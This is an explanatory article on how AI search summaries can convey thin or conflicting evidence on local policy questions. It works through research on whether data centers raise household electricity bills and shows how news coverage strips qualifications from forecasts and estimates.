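# How AI summaries should convey thin evidence on contested local policy questions

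## How an AI summary answers a local policy question

An AI summary is a short answer that a language model writes from its training and from web pages it retrieves when someone asks a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce them, and Google shows them above many of its search results. People use them to ask about recipes and tax forms, and also about their own towns. Suppose a city council will soon vote on a proposed data center, a warehouse of computers that can use as much electricity as a small city. A resident asks an AI system whether the project will raise her electricity bill, and a few seconds later she gets four sentences and a row of links.

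The evidence on her question is thin, meaning it is so scarce, indirect, imprecise or dependent on few sources that one good new study could change the answer. But people have written a lot about the subject. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026 and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Such disputes produce news stories, company statements, petitions and angry posts, and a model can write a fluent answer from this material even if no one has measured what happened to bills.

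Most American adults now read AI summaries at the top of search results. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, 60% said they read them, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share was 72% (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026). About half of adults (49%) use chatbots; 42% use one to search for information and 13% to get news. Internationally, 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

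Pew's list of nine chatbot uses does not include local government, so these figures don't show how many people ask about a council vote. Some people also see an AI summary without seeking one. Users cannot turn off AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Their only option is to choose a filter that shows plain links after they search. Officials use AI tools too. A Georgia city manager wrote laws and policies with ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

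### The empirical question and the value question

How the data center will affect household bills is an empirical question. It has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and future bills will provide evidence. Whether the project is worth having is a value question. Even if everyone in the council chamber agreed that it would add $3 a month to each household's bill and bring the schools $2 million a year, a retiree on a fixed income and a parent of three could want different outcomes without either being wrong about the facts.

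Real disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. Brookings (2026), summarizing a symposium on rural America, held that the central question is how benefits and risks are allocated, rather than whether data centers are good or bad. A dispute over the cost of new power lines, for example, involves both the factual question of how much of it households pay and a value judgment about whether that share is fair.

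An AI summary has to handle predictions and value judgments differently. "Bills will probably rise a little" can turn out right or wrong, so it makes sense to ask how confident the answer should be. No later measurement could settle "The project is probably worth it" unless people had first decided how much a quiet road or a new gymnasium counts. A summary could describe the uncertainty in the bill forecast carefully and still overstep by saying whether the project is worth it.

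### What a finding about bills would look like

Bills go up for many reasons, such as a cold winter or a jump in the price of natural gas. The data center has raised a bill only if the bill is higher than it would have been without the data center, and nobody can observe what it would have been. Researchers estimate this using a comparison group of similar places without a data center.

A hypothetical study compares 40 towns where a large data center opened with 40 similar towns where none did. Over three years, the average monthly bill rises by $12 in the data center towns and $9 in the comparison towns. The difference of $3 a month is the study's estimate, its best single figure for the effect.

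A different 80 towns would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the imagined study, the interval might run from a saving of $1 a month to an increase of $7. Pew's survey likewise has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the interval around the 60% who read AI summaries is about 58.4% to 61.6%. That range covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and Gottfried and colleagues note that question wording can also introduce errors.

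A result is statistically significant, at the usual 5% threshold, if a difference at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The imagined interval includes zero, so the $3 estimate is not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a small saving to an extra $84 a year, so they don't prove that data centers have no effect on bills, though people often read such results that way. A statistically significant effect can also be too small to matter. With enough towns, a difference of ten cents a month could be significant.

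The choice of comparison group can decide the result. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) studied which web pages AI search systems link to. Across all websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Among pages on the same website, those with the block had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The blocks had looked effective because they were more common on websites that the systems already cited often. Data centers raise the same problem because developers choose where to build them. If developers favor places with cheap power, comparing those places with the average town will mislead.

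A finding is a result obtained from data by a stated method, with an estimate and its uncertainty. Coverage means news reports, posts and commentary about a question, whether or not they are based on a finding. A forecast is what someone expects to happen under stated assumptions. The resident's data center does not exist yet, so anything an AI system tells her about its effect on her bill is a forecast, even if it is based on findings from other towns.

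### Why local questions are seldom studied

A few studies of data centers and electricity bills exist, but very likely none covers her utility with a project of this size and this kind of power contract. A single utility may have connected only one or two large data centers, which is too few to separate a project's effect from everything else that happened in the same years. The largest sites built for AI are also recent, while the power plants and lines that serve them take decades to pay off. Utility rates typically change through proceedings that last months, and usable records appear later still, long after the council will have voted.

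Researchers may also lack basic facts about the project. In July 2026, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected the Project Tango data center. Sanchez reports that as of October the public still did not know which company would have used it, although the developer's project manager maintained that the project had met all transparency requirements. Lee (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that communities need openness from companies to assess the effects on local utilities. An economist who doesn't know how much power a customer will draw, and on what terms, has little basis for a forecast.

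### From the question to the answer

The AI system answers anyway, through a process that outsiders can see only in part. They rely on the companies' descriptions and on researchers who record the data a chatbot sends to the browser or repeat questions through APIs. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) describes the choice of sources, the writing of the answer and the display of links as often "black-box platform decisions". The order below is simplified, since a system may search again after seeing its first results.

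**Interpreting the query.** The system rarely searches for exactly what the user typed. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after reviewing the results. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* adds that it can take account of the user's approximate location and saved memories. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 80 questions to ChatGPT's fast GPT-5.5 Instant setting 20 times each. It did not search for the user's exact words in any of the 1,600 runs. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. Rewriting usually helps, but it can skew the evidence the search returns. If "will it raise my bill?" becomes "data center electricity bill increase",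 the search favors pages about increases. If the rewritten query omits the town's name, pages about other states take the place of local ones.

**Recalling training data.** A model has been trained on a lot of text about electricity and data centers and can draw on it without looking anything up. But it has no reliable count of the sources behind that text. A hundred articles about one consultant's forecast may influence it much as a hundred separate studies would, so the weight of evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence there is, can be lost. Recalled material does reach the final answer. In a test on questions about home internet service, Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT named a company the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that company in 46% of cases. They tested a small model on commercial questions, so the figure may not carry over to utility rates.

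**Retrieving and ranking pages.** The search returns a ranked list of candidate pages. According to *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google designed its core ranking systems to surface reliable and relevant information. Ranking therefore involves some judgment of quality, but the judgment is about pages and websites. An article in a reliable newspaper may deserve its high rank even if it accurately reports a councilmember's guess about bills and contains no finding. Google's guide adds that blogs, videos and forum discussions can also feed its AI features.

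The list of candidate pages also changes from run to run. Jiang and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and just 7.7% in 14 or more. This hardly matters when a question has hundreds of good sources. But when only one relevant study exists, two neighbors who ask the same question may not be able to tell that one answer draws on it and the other doesn't.

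**Selecting passages.** AI systems cite only a minority of the pages they find. GPT-5.5 Instant found about 23 pages per question and cited between six and seven, counting pages grouped under a displayed link. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting, on a smaller set of questions, found about 74 and cited eight. Systems may be more likely to cite pages that give them longer extracts. Jiang and colleagues found that 16.9% of extracts from cited pages ran to 500 characters or more, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages, though they caution that length may only reflect the type of source. The order of sources also affects some models. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a source 60% of the time if it came first and 43% if it came last, while Gemini's showed no such preference.

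An extract can also leave out the qualifications on a finding. Studies tend to put the estimate in the opening summary and the limits many pages later. An extract that includes "$3 a month" but stops before "in one state, before the new rates took effect" omits the finding's scope, meaning the places, period, outcome and size of project it applies to.

**Composing the text.** The model then writes a few sentences from the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. Suppose it has the imagined 80-town study, a consultant's forecast that bills will rise if the utility builds two new power plants, and a news story quoting a worried resident. It could write, "Data centers typically raise household bills by several dollars a month." This resembles all three sources but doesn't accurately report any of them. It omits that the study's interval included zero and that the forecast applies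 only if the plants are built.

Qualifications remain after this step as hedges, which are words or numbers that limit a claim's certainty, scope or strength, such as "may", "in the towns studied" or "between a $1 saving and a $7 increase". An answer needs enough hedges to be well calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches what the evidence or the later record supports. About 70% of the claims a well-calibrated source makes at 70% confidence should prove true. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models convey political parties' positions, distinguishes false certainty, which is claiming too much when evidence is missing or vague, from false uncertainty, which is claiming too little when evidence is clear. Attaching "may" to every sentence therefore doesn't make an answer well calibrated, because it makes a well-established fact about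 how utilities set rates sound as doubtful as a guess about next year's bill.

A careful system could probably do the most good at the composition step, because it can still plainly state any limitation that survived retrieval and selection. If the answer omits the limitation, the reader can find it only by opening the sources.

The links in an AI summary are only a partial record of where its answer came from. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate the response, so a link may lead to a page that agrees with a sentence but was not its source. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* points out that a link can also appear beside a statement that its page does not support. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), the displayed links are also not a complete record of what the system retrieved.

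Readers can learn little about a source's quality from a link, even an accurate one. A utility's press release, a forum thread and a study with a comparison group all appear as the same small link, and five links may lead to five articles about one forecast. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) treats citation and source quality as separate things to measure. It cites an audit in which Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found that AI had generated about 16% of the sources that four search systems cited.

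The resident could open the links and check. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents, or somewhat under half of those users, say they always or often click through to the original source. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a source is, but the chatbot generates that assessment the same way it generated the summary.

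## What makes evidence thin: data centers and household electricity bills

At least six studies from 2026 bear on the resident's question. Their headline results range from a 6% fall in household electricity rates to a 25% rise in wholesale prices, so an AI system's answer could vary widely depending on which two or three it retrieved. Much of this disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things in different places and years, but some of it is real.

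### Five ways for evidence to be thin

The number of studies matters only if they are independent. Two papers that use the same federal price records and the same list of data centers will share any errors in those sources.

Design is how well a study separates the effect of data centers from everything else that moves bills. The ideal experiment would assign data centers to towns at random, but nobody will do that, so many researchers use difference-in-differences, the method of the imagined 80-town study. It works only if bills in the two groups of places would have changed in parallel without the data centers. A plain correlation between data centers and prices is weaker evidence, because the factors that lead developers to choose a site can also affect prices there.

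Directness is how closely the measured outcome matches the one in the question. The resident asked about her bill. The retail price per kilowatt-hour is close to that, the wholesale price her utility pays is less direct, and the cost of new power lines is less direct still.

Precision is how narrow the interval around an estimate is. Agreement is whether studies of the same quantity get similar answers. A weakness in one respect can outweigh strength in the others. For example, a precise estimate of the wrong outcome doesn't help the resident much.

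How thin the evidence is also depends on the question. The studies below are decent evidence that data centers did not cause a large increase in the average American household's bill through 2024. They provide only thin evidence on whether the average effect was a small increase or a small decrease, and no direct evidence on how one proposed project will affect one town's bills.

### Weight and balance

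In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence from its balance. The balance is which way the evidence points and how strongly, while the weight is how much evidence there is. A new fact adds weight whether it makes a conclusion more or less likely.

Keynes illustrated this with two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but for the second urn that number reflects ignorance. Answering "50%" for each urn conveys the balance of the evidence correctly but omits its weight.

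Evidence is thin when it has so little weight that one new study could change the estimate a lot. Suppose the only study on a question estimates that household bills rise by $3 a month, and then an equally precise study estimates that they fall by $1. The average drops from $3 to $1. If ten such studies had already averaged $3, the same new result would have lowered the average only to $2.64.

A summary can report the balance of evidence accurately and still mislead. For example, if the only study is small and found an increase, "all available research finds an increase" is true.

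### Why "no detectable effect" differs from "no effect"

Sometimes evidence is absent rather than thin. For example, nobody has measured how the largest AI campuses affect household bills in their first ten years, because none has been open that long. Conflicting evidence is also different from thin evidence. There may be many sound studies of the same quantity, but they reach incompatible answers, and another study of the same kind may not help until someone works out why the results differ.

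A null result is well supported when the estimate is precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. A study whose interval ran from a saving of 30 cents to an increase of 40 cents would meet that standard. The imagined 80-town study would not, because its interval is much wider, though both studies could truthfully report "no statistically significant effect".

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University ran into this problem in work he described in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026). He and his collaborators tracked electricity bills in 22,834 ZIP-level areas across 24 states from 2014 through 2024, using payments that households reported in a Census Bureau survey. They linked the bills to 2,277 operating data centers and tested whether bills rose in a ZIP code after a data center opened, relative to ZIP codes without one.

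The first estimate was an increase of $2.09 a month on an average bill of about $164, which was borderline statistically significant. Comparing data center ZIP codes only with places that had similar bills beforehand lowered the estimate to $0.90, which was not significant. Accounting for changes in local income gave an estimate of $1.84, which was also not significant.

The most informative test used whole utility territories because rates usually apply at that level. The team estimated an increase of $0.35 a month when it counted every utility equally, and a decrease of $2.00 when it weighted utilities by their number of households. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. Garimella called the evidence "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude" but did not say that data centers have no effect.

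A rough calculation supports that caution. The $2.09 estimate is on the edge of statistical significance, so it is about twice its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The standard error is therefore a little over $1. A study this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of roughly $3 a month, or about 2.8 standard errors, at the usual 5% threshold. It would miss a true effect of $1.50 about seven times in ten.

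Comparing ZIP codes with and without data centers also misses any effect that reaches both groups. New Jersey belongs to PJM, a wholesale electricity market that covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. If data centers in Virginia added $5 to every bill in that market, bills would rise equally in both groups of New Jersey ZIP codes, and the estimated effect would be zero. Garimella acknowledged that a ZIP-level study cannot isolate such regional effects, and considered them the bigger risk for New Jersey.

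Evidence is also thin because grid costs take years to reach household bills. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which tracks U.S. counties from 2010 to 2024, finds a three-year lag between a county's first data center and the grid construction that follows, and the cost reaches household rates even later. Garimella's team saw some increases four to five years after an opening, but they could observe few places for that long, and the pattern was not clear across utility territories. Most of the data centers in the sample were also older and much smaller than those companies now plan for AI.

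### How a new customer can raise or lower everyone's rates

More demand for electricity does not necessarily raise prices for households. Much of what they pay for is fixed, such as poles, wires and power plants, and a large new customer can share those costs.

A hypothetical utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it costs the utility 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, total costs rise to $1.05 billion and the average price falls to about 9.5 cents. If the utility has to build plants and lines, and the extra power costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price rises to about 10.9 cents. The average price rises if the added power costs more than the existing average and falls if it costs less.

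In practice, regulators set different rates for households, shops and factories instead of having everyone pay the average, and a large customer may have its own contract. If the data center paid the full 20 cents for its power, households could keep paying 10.

So the direction of the effect can differ from one utility to the next. In *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, Roberts (2026) interviews Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the consulting firm Brattle Group, who estimate that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%, depending on circumstances. In this account, regulators control most of the factors that determine the effect.

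### What the other studies measured

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an energy policy center at MIT, linked the entry of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to utilities' prices and investments. It estimates that entry raises average retail rates by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. Investor-owned utilities account for most of this, with an average effect of 5.6%. The effect was smaller at publicly owned utilities, and cooperatives had no increase, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Prices rose less where utilities made fuller use of their equipment, which is consistent with spreading fixed costs over more electricity. The main limit is the period studied, because its mostly ordinary data centers may be a poor guide to the effect of a single AI campus that draws hundreds of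 megawatts.

A working paper by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, covers more recent additions, from 2020 to 2025, and uses 385 data centers and 42 utilities, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. They estimated that the additions raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's project page for the research, *Watts Behind the AI Revolution*, lists difference-in-differences and synthetic control as the methods. Synthetic control compares each utility with a blend of several others whose combined past prices track its own.

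The average combines results that differ by owner. Rana and colleagues found no discernible price increase from data centers associated with the major technology companies, but did find increases from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. Household effects were also smaller where utilities had experience with large industrial customers and already used more of their infrastructure. The sample has only 42 utilities, so each of these subgroups is small, and the results describe those utilities, not the whole country.

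By contrast, a third paper, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), estimated that data centers lowered residential rates between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research group that utilities own. Developers may choose states for reasons connected to future power prices, which would distort a simple comparison. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, assuming that it influenced which states attracted data centers but had no other link to electricity prices.

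Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to run along interstates. The researchers first predicted each state's data center capacity from the length of highway in the 1947 plan, taking account of the state's population, economic output and residential electricity sales. They then related household electricity prices to the predicted capacity rather than the actual capacity. Economists call the planned highway length, used in this way, an instrument. The 1947 planners were not considering electricity prices in 2020, so the predicted capacity should not reflect developers' guesses about prices.

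The researchers estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowers residential prices by 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. However, their equation is logarithmic, so an exact doubling gives about 2.4%, and the 3.5% matches an increase of roughly 170%. The estimate implies that data center growth in the average customer's state from 2019 to 2024 lowered rates by 6%, but the effect was half as large when the researchers used only data from those years.

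The method has a cost. A highway plan from 1947 never changes, so the researchers could not compare each state with its own past. They compared states within the same region, which leaves room for lasting differences between neighbors that population and output do not capture. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data center growth over the full period, although they calculated the interval in a way that allows for this. They cautioned that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, and so could utilities that build for data centers that then use less power than expected. The data also stop in 2024, a gap noted in Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?*

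The same paper reports a precise null result. Its estimate of the immediate change in prices as capacity grew was zero, with intervals that barely extended past zero. That is decent evidence against a large immediate effect on state averages, but it has little bearing on costs that take five years to reach a bill.

### Studies of costs before they reach the bill

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied who pays for the grid infrastructure that data centers need. Their analysis in *Nature Energy* covered four major U.S. power grids from 2020 to 2025 and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), which drew on the university's announcement and press coverage. They estimated the infrastructure costs linked to data center growth at $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centers paid 38% of that, and residents paid most of the remaining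 $5.13 billion. Lower-income, rural households paid a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

This finding can be consistent with the studies that found small effects or none, because it covers only how the cost of new power lines is divided. A data center that pays 38% of the cost of its new lines may also help pay for old ones. Whether a household ends up paying more because of the data center depends on both amounts.

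Wholesale prices are another step removed from household bills. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, used the release dates of large AI models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, to mark sudden increases in electricity demand. They compared areas around data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after each release, and adjusted for weather and industrial activity. Wholesale prices rose in the PJM zones they studied, by up to 25% in the most affected one.

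"Up to" marks the top of the range in one market during particular periods. The timing is also uncertain because companies rarely disclose where and when they train a model, and Golden and colleagues had verified training information for only four models. A release date is a reasonable but rough stand-in for a jump in use.

Wholesale effects can also be very local. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* associates new data centers in California with an increase of $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour in congestion costs at individual points on the grid. Congestion costs are the extra costs of getting power past a crowded line. Retail rates average costs across a utility's whole territory, so an increase at a few points is much smaller once it is spread across household bills.

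### The estimates in dollars per month

To compare the household estimates, we use a home that consumes 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or one megawatt-hour, a month. At the July 2026 average residential price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a preliminary federal figure that EconoTimes reported, this home pays about $183 a month. For a home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours, each converted amount would be 60% as large. Garimella's team measured bills directly, so their results need no conversion.

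| Study | Years | What changed | Reported effect on households | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella, for the New Jersey State Policy Lab | 2014–2024 | A data center opened in the ZIP code | $0.90 to $2.09 a month higher | +$0.90 to +$2.09 |
| The same study, by utility | 2014–2024 | Data centers opened in the utility's territory | $2.00 lower to $0.35 higher | −$2.00 to +$0.35 |
| Rana and colleagues, reported by Nordqvist | 2020–2025 | Utilities' areas gained data centers | $1.70 per megawatt-hour higher | +$1.70 |
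| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–2024 | Data centers entered | 2.1% higher | +$3.85 |
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | State capacity grew as it did in 2019–2024 | 6% lower | −$11 |

The uncertainty around these central estimates is wide. The interval that Watten and colleagues calculated implies savings of about $4 to more than $30 a month. With their smaller estimate for 2019 to 2024, the saving would be closer to $5, but this figure is rough because the two versions count capacity from different starting years. If the 5.6% effect at investor-owned utilities applies equally to households, it comes to about $10 a month.

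The difference in units alone creates some confusion. The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers attributed 4% of the rise in residential prices to data centers, while the MIT paper attributed 2.1% of the whole price to them. Although 4% is the larger number, an increase of $1.70 on a $183 bill is 0.9%, less than half the MIT estimate.

Converting the results of the cost and wholesale studies into household bills requires further assumptions. If residents had paid all of Feng and You's $5.13 billion in 2025, split equally among the roughly 130 million U.S. households, each household would have paid about $3.30 a month. The average would be higher if only households on the four grids had paid, since there are fewer of them. But utilities usually recover such costs over many years, and the figure leaves out whatever data centers added to other costs.

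How much a 25% increase in wholesale prices adds to a household's bill depends on how long it lasts. Suppose wholesale energy makes up a third of the $183 bill, about $61, and the utility passes on the full increase. If the increase lasted all year, it would add about $15 a month. If it lasted only four weeks, it would add a little over $1 a month, averaged over the year.

### How much of the conflict is real

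Excluding wholesale prices and infrastructure costs, most household estimates range from a saving of $2 to an increase of $4. Garimella's results, the $1.70 estimate and the $3.85 estimate are compatible with one another. A study that can reliably detect only effects of about $3 or more would often miss an effect of $1.70, and could easily miss a slightly larger one.

Differences in place and period could explain much of the remaining disagreement in that group. The MIT paper includes the 2010s and finds larger effects in states that have deregulated electricity generation. The Harvard and Pennsylvania paper covers 42 utilities in the years when AI construction took off. An average effect depends on how many investor-owned utilities, crowded grids and colocation centers are in the sample. The *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity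 Prices* (2026) makes a similar exception for states in PJM, where demand from data centers has pushed some costs onto residential customers.

The EPRI estimate is harder to reconcile with the MIT paper because it covers household retail prices in largely the same years, and its interval rules out any increase. Geography doesn't explain the conflict well. Rates could rise at the utilities that serve data centers while falling 6% across their states only if rates fell most at the utilities without data centers, and there is no obvious reason why that would happen.

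Method is a more likely explanation. When Watten and colleagues compared each state with its own past, without the highway data, a doubling of capacity lowered prices by 0.3%. Nearly all of the 3.5% effect appears only when they add the highway data. The direction of the change is also slightly surprising. If developers had sought cheap power, removing that influence should have moved the estimate toward a price increase. For the estimate to fall, developers must have favored places where prices were rising for other reasons, perhaps because utilities there could connect them quickly. Watten and colleagues call that explanation speculative. Errors in the capacity records could also have pulled the simpler estimate toward zero, in which case the estimate using the highway data would be the better one.

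Outside evidence supports the direction of the estimated effect, though not its size. Latitude Media reports that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in electricity demand was correlated with lower rates. But this correlation can arise because cheap power attracts demand, which is the problem that using highways in the analysis was meant to solve. On present evidence, a small average effect is more believable than a 6% saving, and it could be in either direction.

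### What the evidence permits about one town

In December 2026, someone could fairly tell the resident that data centers probably did not cause a large increase in the average American household's bill through 2024. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* reaches a similar conclusion for the country and most states through 2025, though it notes evidence of increases in some localities. They could also fairly say that bills have risen mostly for other reasons. If $1.70 per megawatt-hour was 4% of the increase in residential prices, the whole increase was about $42 on a 1,000-kilowatt-hour bill, which leaves around $40 for fuel, storms, aging equipment and other causes.

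She can't work out the effect on her own bill from these figures. The $1.70 and the $3.85 are averages over many utilities, and the Brattle range, from a 6% decrease to a 9% increase, would mean anything from saving $11 a month to paying about $16 more. The claim that studies show data centers don't raise bills is also unsupported, because failing to detect an effect of a dollar or two doesn't rule one out. No one can be sure that past trends will continue, either. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* reports that average prices largely tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then outpaced it in 2025, for a range of regional reasons. Virginia's legislative auditors have forecast upward pressure on household bills if the current rate design stays in place.

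The effect on bills in her town depends on whether investors own the utility, how much spare capacity it has, what the data center will pay for new lines, and who covers the cost if the data center uses less power than it promised. National studies average over these details. The utility's contract with the data center and its next request to change rates would contain some of them. Without those documents, an AI summary can describe what has happened elsewhere and which terms would make an increase more likely, but it can't support a claim that her bill will go up by $4, or that it won't go up at all.

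## The difference between news coverage and findings

Most search results for the resident's question will be news coverage. Suppose the local paper reports that a councilmember said at Tuesday's meeting that the data center would add $20 a month to household bills. If the reporter was there and took good notes, the story is strong evidence that the councilmember made this claim. It is evidence about bills only to the extent that the councilmember had a good reason for the number, which might have come from a utility filing or from a neighbor.

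A news report can sometimes be direct evidence, as when a reporter counts the votes on a motion or reads a resident's last twelve bills. Newsrooms also analyze data, and an article that describes the method and gives the result contains a finding, just as a working paper does. A newspaper's reputation doesn't settle whether a given article contains a finding, so the reader needs to know who measured something and how.

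### Why repetition adds little

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Its simplest version uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

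Suppose someone starts with even odds that data centers raised household bills at a certain utility. Then a study finds an increase. Studies of this design find one 75% of the time when data centers did raise bills and 25% of the time when they didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If four more studies find the same thing, each with its own data and its own chances of going wrong, each one multiplies the odds by 3 again, bringing them to 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%.

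Suppose there is only one study and five newspapers write about it. The first article moves the odds to 3 to 1, and the other four leave them there. A reporter working from the study's press release would write the same article whether the study was right or wrong, so her article has a likelihood ratio of 1 for someone who already knows what the study found.

Extra articles help guard against misreporting. If each reporter independently gets the direction of the result wrong one time in ten, a single article has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 (0.70 divided by 0.30). Five articles that agree raise it to 2.9999, but even fifty could not raise it above 3, because the study itself could be wrong however accurately it is reported. The gain is smaller if the reporters copied from one another.

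Many cases fall somewhere in between. Two studies that use the same price records but different methods will usually be worth more than 3 and less than 9 together. To tell the cases apart, a reader or an AI system has to trace the number on each page back to its source. Three widely repeated numbers about AI and data centers show how much can change between the source and the page.

### A remark becomes a measurement

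People arguing about AI's electricity use often claim that a question to ChatGPT uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. The claim began in early 2023, when John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times more than a keyword search. The story, which The Japan Times (2023) carried, was about the expense of adding AI to Google Search. Such computing costs include chips and buildings as well as electricity.

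*From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, traces how the remark was used afterwards. In October 2023 De Vries, a doctoral candidate in Amsterdam, combined it with a 2009 Google blog post that put the electricity for an average search at 0.3 watt-hours. He multiplied that by ten to get 3 watt-hours, named both sources, and presented the result as a rough estimate. In May 2024 Goldman Sachs stated that a ChatGPT query needs nearly ten times as much electricity as a Google search, and a month later the *Washington Post* repeated the ratio.

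So a remark about dollars, from an executive with no connection to OpenAI, had come to be reported as a fact about ChatGPT's electricity use. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 news articles from a search for ChatGPT's energy consumption. Of these, 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the ten-times comparison, while only 5 explicitly called for transparency or caution. If those 53 articles all go back to Hennessy, together they provide about as much evidence as his remark alone, which is modest evidence about Google's costs in 2023.

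*How Hungry is AI?* (2025) later gave a much lower estimate of 0.42 watt-hours, give or take 0.13, for a short query to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. That is about 40% more than a search. Its figures for medium-length queries are a little over 1 watt-hour each, or around four times a search, so the ratio depends heavily on what people ask. These figures don't prove that the 3 watt-hour estimate was wrong for the ChatGPT of early 2023. The comparison also still uses the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google gave in 2009, which was always the least reliable part of the calculation.

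### A forecast becomes an observation

The most often quoted forecast about Virginia households comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). JLARC projected that generation and transmission costs for a typical residential customer of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, on top of inflation. These costs were about $90 a month in 2023 for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

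The range reflects four scenarios that differ in how much new demand the grid serves and whether utilities meet the Virginia Clean Economy Act's requirement to move to carbon-free power.

| Demand served | Clean Economy Act | Added by 2030 | Added by 2040 | JLARC's view of building enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that data centers would want | Met | $23 a month | $37 a month | Very difficult |
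| All that data centers would want | Not met | $22 | $33 | Very difficult |
| Half of that | Met | $7 | $14 | Difficult |
| Half of that | Not met | $6 | $14 | Difficult |

The $37 figure therefore applies to a scenario in which Virginia adds solar farms at twice the 2024 rate and builds more wind power than all the offshore sites secured so far could supply. Bills could rise by more than that, because JLARC left out local distribution and some transmission costs. JLARC also found that data centers were paying their full cost of service at the time, and it described rate changes that could shield households from part of the increase.

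Accounts of JLARC's forecast often leave out its qualifications. NBC Washington reported that customers would have to pay up to $37 more a month by 2040, where JLARC had written "could". The Henrico Citizen described a possible "$37 monthly bill increase". Clean Virginia's *The Rising Cost of Power* (2025), a blog post by an advocacy group, said the data center boom "is going to cost" residents significantly more, then gave $23 and $37 as what households could face. Axios' *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025) was more careful, keeping "could", "up to" and the forecast's assumption of unconstrained demand.

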